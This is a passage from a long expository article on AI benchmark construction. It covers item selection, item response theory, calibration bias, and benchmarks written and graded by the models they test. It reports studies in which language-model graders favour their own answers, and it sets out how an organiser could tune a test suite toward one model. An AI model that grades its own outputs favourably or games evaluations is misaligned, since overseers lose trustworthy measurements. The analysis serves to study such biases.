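The resulting ranking was close to the one from ImageNet, the standard test, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but PNASNet-5-Large fell from third place to seventh. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (73.36% and 73.31%) but finished ninth and eleventh, with the deeper ResNet101 between them.

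Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, applied the method to eight language models. For each of four skills, they generated 30,000 instructions from existing benchmarks. Written answers seldom match exactly, so the program selects instructions one at a time, taking the one with the lowest value of

similarity of the two answers + λ × similarity to the instructions already chosen

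The second part prevents repetition, and λ sets its weight. Without this part, four of the ten writing instructions chosen were about poetry. Ten instructions for each of the 28 model pairs gave 280 comparisons per skill, and 13 postgraduate volunteers picked the better answer or declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo came first overall and Gemini Pro second. The first five places matched those on Chatbot Arena, which needed far more votes.

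The selection rule is symmetric because the distance from A's answer to B's is the same as from B's to A's. It also uses no answer key, so nobody knows which model an item will help when it is selected. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, a supporter of A who had the key could keep the 80 that only A got right and drop the 140 that only B got right. A random draw of 50 from these 220 questions would instead contain about 18 wins for A and 32 for B, so the better model would probably still come first. Its lead would grow from 6 percentage points to about 27 because the draw leaves out the questions on which the models agree. Wang and colleagues warn that the method only compares models and can't measure how good a model is.

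Selecting the largest disagreements, rather than a random sample of them, can favour the less accurate model. Suppose classifier A mislabels 200 of 1,000 photographs, always as something closely related, while classifier B mislabels 50, always as something absurd. If A labels those 50 correctly, the 30 largest disagreements are all errors by B, and A wins 30 to 0 although B is more accurate. There may be good reasons to punish absurd errors more heavily, but whoever chooses the distance measure makes that decision before the models are compared.

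Feng and colleagues tried three measures of similarity on the writing instructions. GPT-4 Turbo came first with two of them, but Gemini Pro led by one rating point with the third, 1061 to 1060. The order was otherwise almost unchanged. Someone who saw all three rankings before choosing a measure could still choose which model won, so fixing the rule in advance helps only if nobody has already tried the alternatives.

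The pool can also favour a model. Feng and colleagues generated their mathematics instructions from GSM8K, which would give an advantage to a model trained on similar problems. Judges in the writing test also tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 words on average, and ChatGLM3-6B, which came last, wrote 221. A symmetric selection rule can't correct for any of this, because it doesn't affect which answers people like.

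### Choosing items by what they reveal about ability

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the properties of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) explain it for classifiers. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 88% when a = 2 but only to 62% when a = 0.5. A third parameter can allow for lucky guesses. A negative a means that weaker models are more likely to be right, which Cardoso and colleagues treat as a warning that the item may be faulty.

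*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss items with different discrimination.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use these estimates to choose items for each model individually. They first estimated a and b for six benchmarks from the results of 102 earlier models. A new model gets one item, the program updates its estimate of θ, and the next item is the one with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would sharpen the estimate:

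information = a² × P × (1 − P)

For a model with an estimated ability of 1, three items might compare as follows:

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 50% | **1.00** |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Z | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.06 |

The program picks X because Y is so hard that a wrong answer would reveal little, and Z barely separates strong models from weak ones. The formula doesn't include any model's name, and any two models with the same estimated ability get the same next item.

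Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six language models at many points during their training. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten items per benchmark, the average distance was 20.0 places for random items scored by accuracy and 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. With 500 items, the distances were closer, at 9.1 and 8.3. Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in an adaptive set compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU items.

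Adaptive selection has since spread to other kinds of test, including tests of coding agents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and predicts a model's results from 1% to 3% of the questions. But in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive tests give different models different items, which makes the models harder to compare directly.

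### How calibration models can tilt the selection

The values of a and b come from the models used for calibration (the 102 earlier models in Fluid Benchmarking), so whoever chooses those models influences which items look informative. Hofmann and colleagues require a to be positive, which means that a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item, so the formula cannot represent complementarity. If a generally weaker model reliably beats a stronger one on some item, that result can only be fitted as noise. The item gets an a close to zero, and because the information formula squares a, the item is practically ruled out.

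Suppose that two developers' models have different strengths. Item 1 suits developer A's models and item 2 suits developer B's. An organiser calibrates with four large models from one developer and four small ones from the other, where the large ones are better overall. Discrimination here is simply the share of large models that are right minus the share of small ones:

| Calibration models | Item 1: large, small | Discrimination | Item 2: large, small | Discrimination |
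|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large from A, small from B | 4 of 4, 1 of 4 | **+0.75** | 1 of 4, 3 of 4 | −0.50 |
| Large from B, small from A | 1 of 4, 3 of 4 | −0.50 | 4 of 4, 1 of 4 | **+0.75** |

A program that keeps the most discriminating items will keep item 1 and drop item 2 if it uses the first group, and do the opposite if it uses the second. If the organiser uses the first group and a new large model from each developer then takes the test, A's model has the advantage. The organiser could still say truthfully that the program had kept the most informative items, and the two new models would not have influenced the selection.

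This is an extreme example, and a large, mixed group of calibration models should weaken the effect. But such groups can be less mixed than they look. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrates with 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard, which represent only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats this as harmless for the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Families with many near-copies still carry more weight, which matters if their strengths differ from those of other families. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds some sign of such differences. In its plot of models by ability and average response, those derived from Mistral mostly form a separate branch.

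A single ability score can't represent such patterns. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) uses a more flexible version of the theory, which also maps how particular models interact with particular items. Hofmann and colleagues' method worked less well when they gave each model several abilities. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, question whether the usual estimation tools suit AI, because benchmarks have far more items and far fewer test-takers than the human exams those tools were designed for.

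Calibration also becomes outdated as models improve. If a new model is better than every calibration model, the program soon reaches items that no calibration model solved. It gives all these items the same maximum difficulty and can't rank them, so it is least reliable for the strongest models, whose order people care about most. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly. Ling and colleagues report that when new models differ greatly from earlier ones, a random sample can do about as well as a sample chosen from past results.

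Differential item functioning (DIF), a standard check in educational testing, identifies items on which test-takers from one group do better than equally able test-takers from another. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) adapts it to model families. After adjusting for capability, it estimates how much each item favours or penalises each family, with the effects on an item adding up to zero. The paper cautions that a large effect shows a difference between families but does not show that the item is unfair. An inspector could use these estimates to find a test suite that leans towards one family, but a supporter of that family could also use them to select the items that favour it most from a pool.

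The check also needs many models from each developer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to HarmBench, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. No other named developer had enough models for a stable comparison of individual items, so this version of the check could not show whether the test favours a company with only two or three models.

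## Benchmarks written by the models they test

Language models now often write test questions, as GPT-4 did for AutoBencher, and the model that writes a test may also take it. If its questions are easier for it than for other models, the test will favour it even though nobody intended that. Two studies from 2025 found this effect, but most studies from 2026 found little of it.

### Translation tests that each model wins

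Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a complete translation test. The main results concern four languages that the models know less well than English: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. For each language the procedure was as follows:

1. One model writes 200 texts in the language. The prompt specifies a topic, style and length for each text, to keep them varied.
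2. All three models translate every text into English.
3. The model that wrote the texts grades each translation from 1 to 6.
4. The researchers turn the grades for each text into ranks, then average the ranks.

These are the average ranks over the four languages, where 1 is best:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
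| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Each model comes first on its own test. Claude comes last on both of the others, yet wins its own by the widest margin. Xu and colleagues measure the bias of model i as

bias(i) = rank of i on its own test − average rank of i on the other models' tests

For Claude this gives 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.550. A more negative number means that a model favours itself more. The formula uses the rivals' tests as an unbiased baseline, but Gemini and GPT also favour themselves, which pushes Claude down on their tests. Part of Claude's −0.550 therefore comes from their bias.

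To separate writing from grading, the team also had MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations, grade the results. In a third experiment the models only graded, using texts that people had written. The table gives the bias in each case:

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
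| Grades only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

The increase from the first row to the second is significant for all three models (p < 0.05). That test compares the two rows, so it doesn't show whether the smaller figures in the first row differ from zero. The bias from writing and grading together was significant for every model in every language except for Gemini on Kurdish, where it was 0.005.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other. Their figures support this for Claude, whose combined bias is larger than the two separate biases added together. But Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when they only graded than when they did both jobs. The third row uses different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the bias comes from grading.

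### Narrow texts and a partial remedy

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias from writing to the narrowness of the texts. A model that knows a language poorly relies on a small stock of words and phrases, which it can then translate better than its rivals can. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the rivals' texts, even when the topics differed. Some were extremely repetitive, with 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's repeating the same four-word sequence at least ten times. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts into English, Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of cases, GPT in 87% and Claude in 95%.

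Claude produced no such texts, which is consistent with the small bias from its writing. Repetition therefore can't explain why Claude favoured itself most when it also graded.

The effect mostly disappears when the models write in English. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15 and the direction varied. The pattern is less consistent for open-ended chat prompts. Gemini and Claude were almost neutral on English prompts, but GPT's bias was −0.205, about the same as its −0.218 on Bemba prompts.

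If narrow texts cause the bias, more varied ones should reduce it. From each model's 200 texts, the team selected the 50 most alike and the 50 least alike. With MetricX-QE as the grader, the varied texts reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. Claude's went from −0.205 to +0.045. But varied texts can't remove a bias that enters at the grading stage. When Claude also graded, its bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts, against −0.685 on the similar ones, and GPT's hardly changed.

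### Answer keys that contain the writer's mistakes

A mathematics question has one right answer, so it might seem that a model can't favour itself there. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, found that it can, because the model that writes the question usually writes the answer key too. They define self-bias in two steps:

- relative performance = accuracy of the model ÷ average accuracy of a group of reference models
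- self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-written benchmark

Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written benchmark and 72% on the one it wrote, and the reference models average 60% on both. Its relative performance rises from 1.10 to 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote questions and answered one another's. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or roughly 6 and 3.5 percentage points if the reference models average 60%. Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes:

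| Possible cause | Test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Familiar subjects | The model writes the questions; o3-mini rewords and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Errors in the key | The model writes the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three figures for mathematics add up to more than the total of 0.103, so they overlap, but errors in the answer key clearly matter most. If a model wrongly calculates that a certain month has 22 working days, it will put 22 in the key and give the same answer when tested. It then gains a mark, and every model that answers correctly loses one.

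Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models match their own keys at least as often as they match keys written by random members of the group. This needn't hold for each model separately, because an inconsistent model can do worse on its own test than on a rival's. Suppose that on one question model P always answers A, while model Q answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Q matches P's key 60% of the time, but its own only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

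The size of each model's self-bias is uncertain because the human-written benchmarks were probably in some models' training data. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Prior exposure raises a model's score on the human-written benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is and that of the other models look larger.

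Their remedy, also called SILENCER, combines several models. The models share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider each answer after seeing what the others gave. The program then merges their benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged benchmark. In mathematics the self-bias fell as follows:

| Stage | Self-bias |
|---|---|
| Each model writes its own benchmark | 0.121 |
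| With shared topics, rewording and revised answers | 0.100 |
| With the benchmarks merged in equal parts | 0.022 |
| With weights | 0.014 |

Most of the improvement came from merging the benchmarks. Revising the answers raised the accuracy of the keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so most of the errors remained, but each model's own errors affect only a fraction of the questions in a merged benchmark. Across all settings, the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

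### A larger study with smaller effects

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had six models write questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think). The task had nine versions, some in Chinese and some with images, and ten models answered the questions. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed checks for ambiguity, wrong answers and other faults.

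For each family of models, they compared its accuracy on questions written by its own models with its accuracy on all the other questions. The gaps were usually modest, and some were negative. In the English computer science version, where eight models wrote questions and twelve answered them, the gaps ranged from −9.1 to +2.6 points.

A plain gap of this kind also depends on how hard a family's questions are for everyone. Zheng and colleagues report the average score on each writer's questions, which allows a rough correction:

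| Family | Own-family gap (points) | How much easier its questions were for the whole panel (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 |

Subtracting the second column from the first leaves every family except Claude within about 1.2 points of zero. Qwen's apparent handicap disappears because its questions were hard for every model. Claude's shrinks but remains at about 6 points, so Claude does seem to have written questions that suited other models better. The correction is approximate because the second column leaves out questions that another model had to grade.

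Faulty questions also make a benchmark less informative. The checks removed 3.5% of the questions written by GPT-5 mini, the best writer, and 14.1% of those by Qwen3-Next. Across the six writers, those that lost more questions tended to have lower discrimination on their remaining questions, with a correlation of −0.62. Faults that the checks missed could explain this, since an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key lowers the scores of strong models as well as weak ones. But with only six writers, chance would produce a correlation this strong almost one time in five. In a human audit of 146 questions, at least one of two raters found a fatal flaw in 3.4%.

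### Why the results differ

The studies differ in how they determine the right answers. *SemVerBench* (2026) is an extreme case. Its questions are about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 60 questions per family, but the team discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to produce the answer key.

No model did significantly better on its own family's questions. The largest advantage was 10 points for GPT-4.1 (p ≈ 0.10), while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14 points worse on questions from its own family (p = 0.02). With six models tested, one result as unusual as Gemini's would occur by chance about one time in nine. The sample is also too small to rule out an advantage of a few points.

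| Study | Who supplies the key or the grade | Languages of the questions | Filtering | Effect on the writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The writer grades | Bemba, Aymara, Luo, Kurdish | None | Each writer ranks first |
| Yuan and colleagues | The writer supplies the key | English | The writer's own checks | Advantage of 0.06 to 0.10 in relative performance |
| Zheng and colleagues | The writer supplies the key, and other models check it | English, Chinese | 11% of questions removed | Usually small, in either direction |
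| *SemVerBench* | Two programs supply the key | English | Disputed questions removed | No significant advantage |

The bias shrinks as the model that writes the benchmark loses control over the marking, as we would expect if most of the bias comes from grading and faulty answer keys. In BenchBench, 78% of responses could be checked against an exact answer, and an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the rest. Language and filtering change along with the marking, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues also used newer models, which may make fewer mistakes in their answer keys.

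*Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of grading, finds that model judges prefer answers from their own model family. The preference falls by 61% after allowing for how predictable the text is to the judge, but remains significant.

Two more studies tested whether models do better on questions they wrote themselves and found almost no advantage. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), none of the four model families scored highest on the benchmark it had generated. *DevBench* (2026) collected programming problems from three models, and the rankings on the three sets correlated at 0.91 or higher.

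However, filtering can add its own bias if a panel of models decides which questions stay. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar and translation benchmark, used a panel of models from five families. As with AFLite, the filtering lowered the scores of models related to those doing the filtering. On subsets chosen without their own family's panel member, Meta's models gained 0.12 relative to the others on a score with a maximum of 1, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07.

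### Tests drawn from one developer's usage records

A developer can also build a test from records of how people use its models. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TraceDance* at ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models. Their program searches recorded AI agent sessions for a given kind of bad behaviour, such as repeating a failed command unchanged. It cuts the record just before the mistake and prompts another model for the next step. Three language models then grade that step. The program produced 4,125 items from 252,557 sessions, most run by Doubao models.

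Such a test could favour or disadvantage a newer Doubao model. The newer model might find a record full of its predecessor's steps easier to work with. But every item marks a point where the earlier model went wrong, and the newer one may have the same weakness.

Min and colleagues tested nine models and compared each one's pass rate with the average of the other eight on the same items. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro was 4.1 points below that average on items from Doubao sessions and 3.2 points below it on the rest. The difference of 0.9 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.9 to +1.1, and the intervals for the other eight models also include zero. On items from Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's direct predecessors alone, the difference was 1.2 points.

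The records gave Doubao no measurable advantage, and any penalty was probably no more than about 3 points. A penalty of that size could still change some rankings, because the three models ranked below Doubao were all within 0.6 points of it.

The graders were less neutral than the records. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was both a judge and one of the models tested, was relatively more lenient towards its own responses, by 0.22 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such preference. Leaving out either judge didn't change that judge's own rank.

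### Choosing the writer on purpose

Organisers who know about these biases can tune a test suite to favour one model by choosing which model writes it. They don't need to search over questions or see a rival model's internals, and they can truthfully say that a leading model wrote the test from a neutral prompt.

The translation results show that when the model that writes a test also grades it, an organiser could put any of the three models first by choosing which of the three tests to publish. Each model also favoured itself when grading with human-written texts, so choosing the grader may be enough to determine which model comes first.

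When answers can be checked exactly, a model's advantage on tasks written by its own family is usually too small and uncertain to rely on, but an organiser can look for exceptions. In *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), models from several families wrote tasks for AI agents, and a program checked whether each agent had produced the required effects. The average advantage was only 0.5 points, but GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 28 points. An organiser who published only the GLM tasks could report a score of 72% for GLM-5.1 instead of the 50% it achieved overall. Its rank would depend on whether its rivals also scored higher on those tasks.

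A model doesn't always score highest on questions written by its own family. In the computer science version of BenchBench, Claude got 79.0% right on its own questions and 88.1% on those from other families, so someone who wanted to favour Claude would do better to choose a different question writer.

Some of the gain from such a choice would be luck. A score near 90% on 250 questions varies by about 2 points by chance, so picking the most favourable of eight equally neutral suites would raise the chosen model's score by nearly 3 points. As with selected items, the organiser can remove the effect of luck by testing again, this time with a second batch of questions from each writer.

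Kamiński and colleagues recomputed the leaderboard without the tasks that each model's own family wrote. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the order of the 24 models otherwise hardly changed. This check detects an advantage that comes from tasks written by a model's own family, but it would miss an organiser who had tried several unrelated writers and published the suite that happened to suit the target model. To detect that, an inspector would have to commission new suites from other writers and see whether the target kept its lead.

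## How optimiser benchmarks and AI evaluations differ

The search that put EAX ahead of LKH and the attempts to put one AI model ahead of another both compare two systems' results. Six differences between exam questions and maps, or between AI models and solvers, affect how easily somebody could tune a test suite to favour one AI model. Most of them make the task easier in one way and harder in another.

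### Whether an altered test is still valid

Any set of points is a valid map, so a search for maps can make any change, but changing a question can make it invalid. If a random edit leaves a question valid nine times out of ten, only about 35% of questions are still valid after ten edits, and a search that rewards wrong answers tends to keep the invalid ones. Expert checking helps, but it is slow and imperfect. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

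This makes a tuned suite much harder to evolve, but it hardly affects an organiser who selects existing items without rewording them.

An item must also test the skill that the suite claims to test, but this requirement still leaves an organiser room to favour one model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they hid the options, and the two specialised medical models, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most. Part of the fall may come from questions that have several defensible answers when no options are given. Either version could pass as a test of medical knowledge, so an organiser who wanted to favour MedGemma could choose the one with options.

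### Repeating a run and marking it

Many solvers use random numbers, as AI models do. But a researcher can usually fix a solver's random seed, rerun it as often as time allows and compare each tour with the shortest one. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that most companies selling access to AI models don't offer a seed, or don't guarantee that it will keep giving the same result. Over 30 runs, the models' scores overlapped so much that one run from each could reverse their order. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each AI agent and finds that results varied even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. A gain of 3 points on a single run could be due to chance.

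Because of this noise, the builder of a tuned suite needs some extra runs to check which wins recur, since only those are worth keeping. The noise also makes tuning somewhat harder to detect, because an inspector who can't reproduce a 3-point lead could attribute it to luck as easily as to tuning.

Faulty marking is more useful to an organiser who wants to favour one model in an AI evaluation than in an optimiser benchmark. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) first marked responses with a program that looked for the first letter that could be an answer, and it misread models that wrote at length. Chen noticed the fault and marked all the stored responses again with a better program, which changed accuracy by an average of 5 points per model, but by 26 points for Llama 4 Maverick. An organiser who preferred the first ranking could have kept the original marks.

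Even correcting an answer key can favour one model. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. On 20 of them, the target answers correctly and the rival's wrong answer matches the key. On the other 20, the roles are reversed, so the errors cancel out. If the organiser rechecks only the questions on which the target was marked wrong, they will find only the first 20 errors. Correcting these raises the target's score by 2 percentage points and lowers the rival's by 2, although every correction is justified.

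A general adjustment for errors would not fix this. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes one in the organisation's index of overall capability. Because 43% of the main FrontierMath problems originally had errors, the index uses 57% as the highest possible score on that version. The adjustment is the same for every model, so it can't correct for faults that lower one model's score more than another's.

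### How often a weaker model wins

Different solvers for the travelling salesman problem do well on different maps. In a comparison described by Kerschke and colleagues, the best single solver had a PAR10 score of 36.30 seconds, while choosing the best solver for each map would have given 10.73. A selector that chose solvers based on the maps' features scored 16.75 seconds, closing about three quarters of that gap, so the features were a fairly reliable guide to which solver to use.

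An AI model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others. Researchers measure this by calculating how much of the variation in scores a single hidden factor can explain. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In sets of cognitive tests for people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a larger and more varied collection of benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs testing different kinds of skill.

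These figures make close competitors look more alike than they are. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations. In Krakauer's data, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has just four models, so this is weak evidence at most. The figures also depend on the method. The 75% comes from one that accounts separately for measurement error, while Krakauer and Epoch AI both used principal component analysis, which, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, does not.

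Differences between models that the common factor doesn't explain can still favour a developer. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component that was only borderline significant. It had agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, at one end and vision and advanced mathematics at the other. Five Claude models scored highest on this component and five OpenAI models scored lowest. An organiser could therefore have helped Claude by including more agentic tasks, or OpenAI's models by including more vision and mathematics, and either suite would have looked like a reasonable test of general ability.

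Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, so even a suite of obscure skills would rank the models in much the same order. Or developers may be improving many unrelated skills at once because customers want all of them. In that case, a suite of skills that one developer had neglected could produce a very different ranking. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence that developers' choices matter.

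Models with similar scores also differ on individual questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared stored answers from models with more than 60% accuracy. Pairs of these models disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on 17% to 32% in GPQA. The models are old by now. Sometimes both answers were wrong, so these figures are upper limits on the share of questions that could separate a pair.

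They still leave an organiser some room to favour one model. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on 16% of the questions and one of them is right each time, so that each is the only one right on 8%. If the organiser drops the 8% that only the rival gets right, the favoured model leads by 8 ÷ 92, or 8.7 percentage points. That would matter on most leaderboards, but it is tiny compared with the gaps between solvers, because a model can lose only one mark per question.

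Stronger models also have gaps of this kind. Chen tested 15 recent models on MMLU-Pro. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 85% of the questions correctly, but 97% were answered correctly by at least one of the 15. So on 12% of the questions, Sonnet was wrong and another model was right, sometimes by a lucky guess. On an easier mix of benchmarks, the corresponding figure for the best model was 4.4%. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports gaps of 11 to 37 points on five benchmarks. Luck seems to explain only part of this, because the result changed little on 5,000 questions when the majority of ten answers decided whether a model was right.

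The winning AI model is much harder to predict than the winning solver. Chen tried four programs that choose a model for each question, much as an algorithm selector chooses a solver for each map. The best closed 9% of the gap, which was not distinguishable from zero. One of the four, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, picked the same model every time. Chen concludes that the text of a question is little help in predicting which leading model will get it right when they disagree.

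A supporter of LKH can describe the kind of map that suits it and generate more such maps, whereas a supporter of an AI model will often have to run both models and pick favourable questions one by one. This isn't difficult, and the chosen questions may have no common theme for an inspector to notice, but the model's lead probably won't carry over to new questions.

Shared mistakes leave fewer questions that can separate two models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one of the collections it examined, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors also coincided more among more accurate models. The target may therefore fail the same questions as its rival. Many other questions are answered correctly by every model. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian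 financial regulation, every model got the same 143 questions right and the same 5 wrong. No selection among those 148 questions could have changed the order of any two models.

This difference makes tuning harder, especially when the aim is to favour a weak model over a much stronger one. When two models have nearly equal scores, a shift of a few points may be enough, and their disagreements are large enough to produce it.

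### What the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees

A theorem might seem to settle whether every system can win somewhere. David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997. It concerns solvers that look for good inputs to an unknown function, and it assumes that:

- there are finitely many inputs and finitely many possible values
- every way of assigning values to inputs is equally likely
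- a solver learns about the function only by trying inputs, and never tries the same one twice
- performance depends only on the values found after a given number of tries, and computing time doesn't count.

Under these assumptions, any two solvers *a* and *b* do equally well on average. For any sequence of values *v* that a solver might see in *m* tries,

Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all possible functions *f*.

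For example, three inputs that each have a value of 0 or 1 allow eight functions. Solver A tries input 1 first and solver B tries input 3 first, and a solver wins if it alone finds a 1 on its first try. A wins on the two functions where input 1 is 1 and input 3 is 0, B wins on the two where these values are reversed, and they tie on the other four. In general, two solvers must have equal averages over all functions under the theorem, so if they perform differently on any function, there must be instances that favour each of them.

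Much the same argument applies to multiple-choice questions if every possible answer key is equally likely. If two models disagree on 160 of 1,000 questions, one key matches the first model's answers on all 160 and another matches the second's. With four options per question, each model averages 25% over all the keys. But nearly all of these keys mark false answers as correct, such as that Naples is north of Milan or that 7 × 8 is 54.

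An organiser who wants sound questions has to use the true answer key, and the theorem gives no reason to expect each model to beat the other on some questions marked with that key. Both models were trained on text about the same world, and one may correctly answer every question the other can, and more. The theorem doesn't explain the travelling salesman results either, because EAX and LKH are given the whole map, and real tour lengths follow rules that an arbitrary function would not.

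### What a search costs and what it needs to see

Bossek and colleagues allowed 48 hours of searching for each 500-city map, whereas AI models answer exam questions in seconds or minutes. Chen spent about $270 on all the reported experiments, including one with 67 models. Once the answers are stored, an organiser can try thousands of different selections without running a model again. Yang and Wang used answers already collected by the MMLU-Pro team and another project, so they didn't have to run the models for their comparison. Anyone with access to such records could use them to select items that favour a chosen model.

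Long agent tasks would cost far more per item, and people have to check newly written questions. But cost is not a real obstacle to selecting questions from an existing pool, so a tuned suite is easier to build for AI models than for solvers.

Access to the systems matters mainly for rewording questions, because the search uses the target model's probabilities, and a closed competitor's are usually hidden. Even with full access, Dubrovsky and colleagues used only MMLU's small development set because the method required so much computation.

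### Models that change after the test

Five years after the 2019 study, LKH with its usual candidate list was still losing on EAX's maps, until researchers repaired it. AI models change sooner. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models released between July 2024 and July 2026, and 13 were less than 18 months old at the time. They also recorded the exact model version and time of every request, because companies update the models behind an online service without notice. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

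A suite tuned to favour one AI model may therefore stop working after the rival's next release. But most of the publicity for a new model comes in its first weeks, so a suite that works for a month may be enough. Model updates also make an accusation of tuning harder to prove, because if the lead has gone by the time an inspector reruns the suite, either the first result was unsound or one of the models has changed.

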